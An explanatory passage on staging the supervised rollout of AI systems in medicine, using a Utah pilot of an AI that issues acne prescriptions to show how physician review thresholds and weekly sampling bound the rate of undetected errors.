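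Rolling back to the old policy works only if that policy is still installed and can take over from wherever the new one stops. The owner should therefore practise switching back, including partway through an attempt, before the supervised trial.

A stage must last until its results arrive. If a new dosing policy can cause harm that takes three months to appear, a clinic that treats its 300th patient today must wait three months before it can count 300 trials without harm.

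### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 loosens supervision in a similar way, by allowing an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions. The system does not learn by trial and error on patients.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI system that can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample.

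The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla Health must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must approve any change in writing. Nolla Health also can't use its terms of service to escape legal liability for harm the system causes.

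Starting with mild treatments makes sense because most mistakes should be recoverable, but the patient numbers give only modest evidence about rare errors. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be 3%, and after 500 cases without one, it could still be 0.6%. These limits assume that the reviewers catch every error.

The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a problem before it affects many people. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and physicians check 20. They would find the first error after about five and a half weeks on average, and by then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription.
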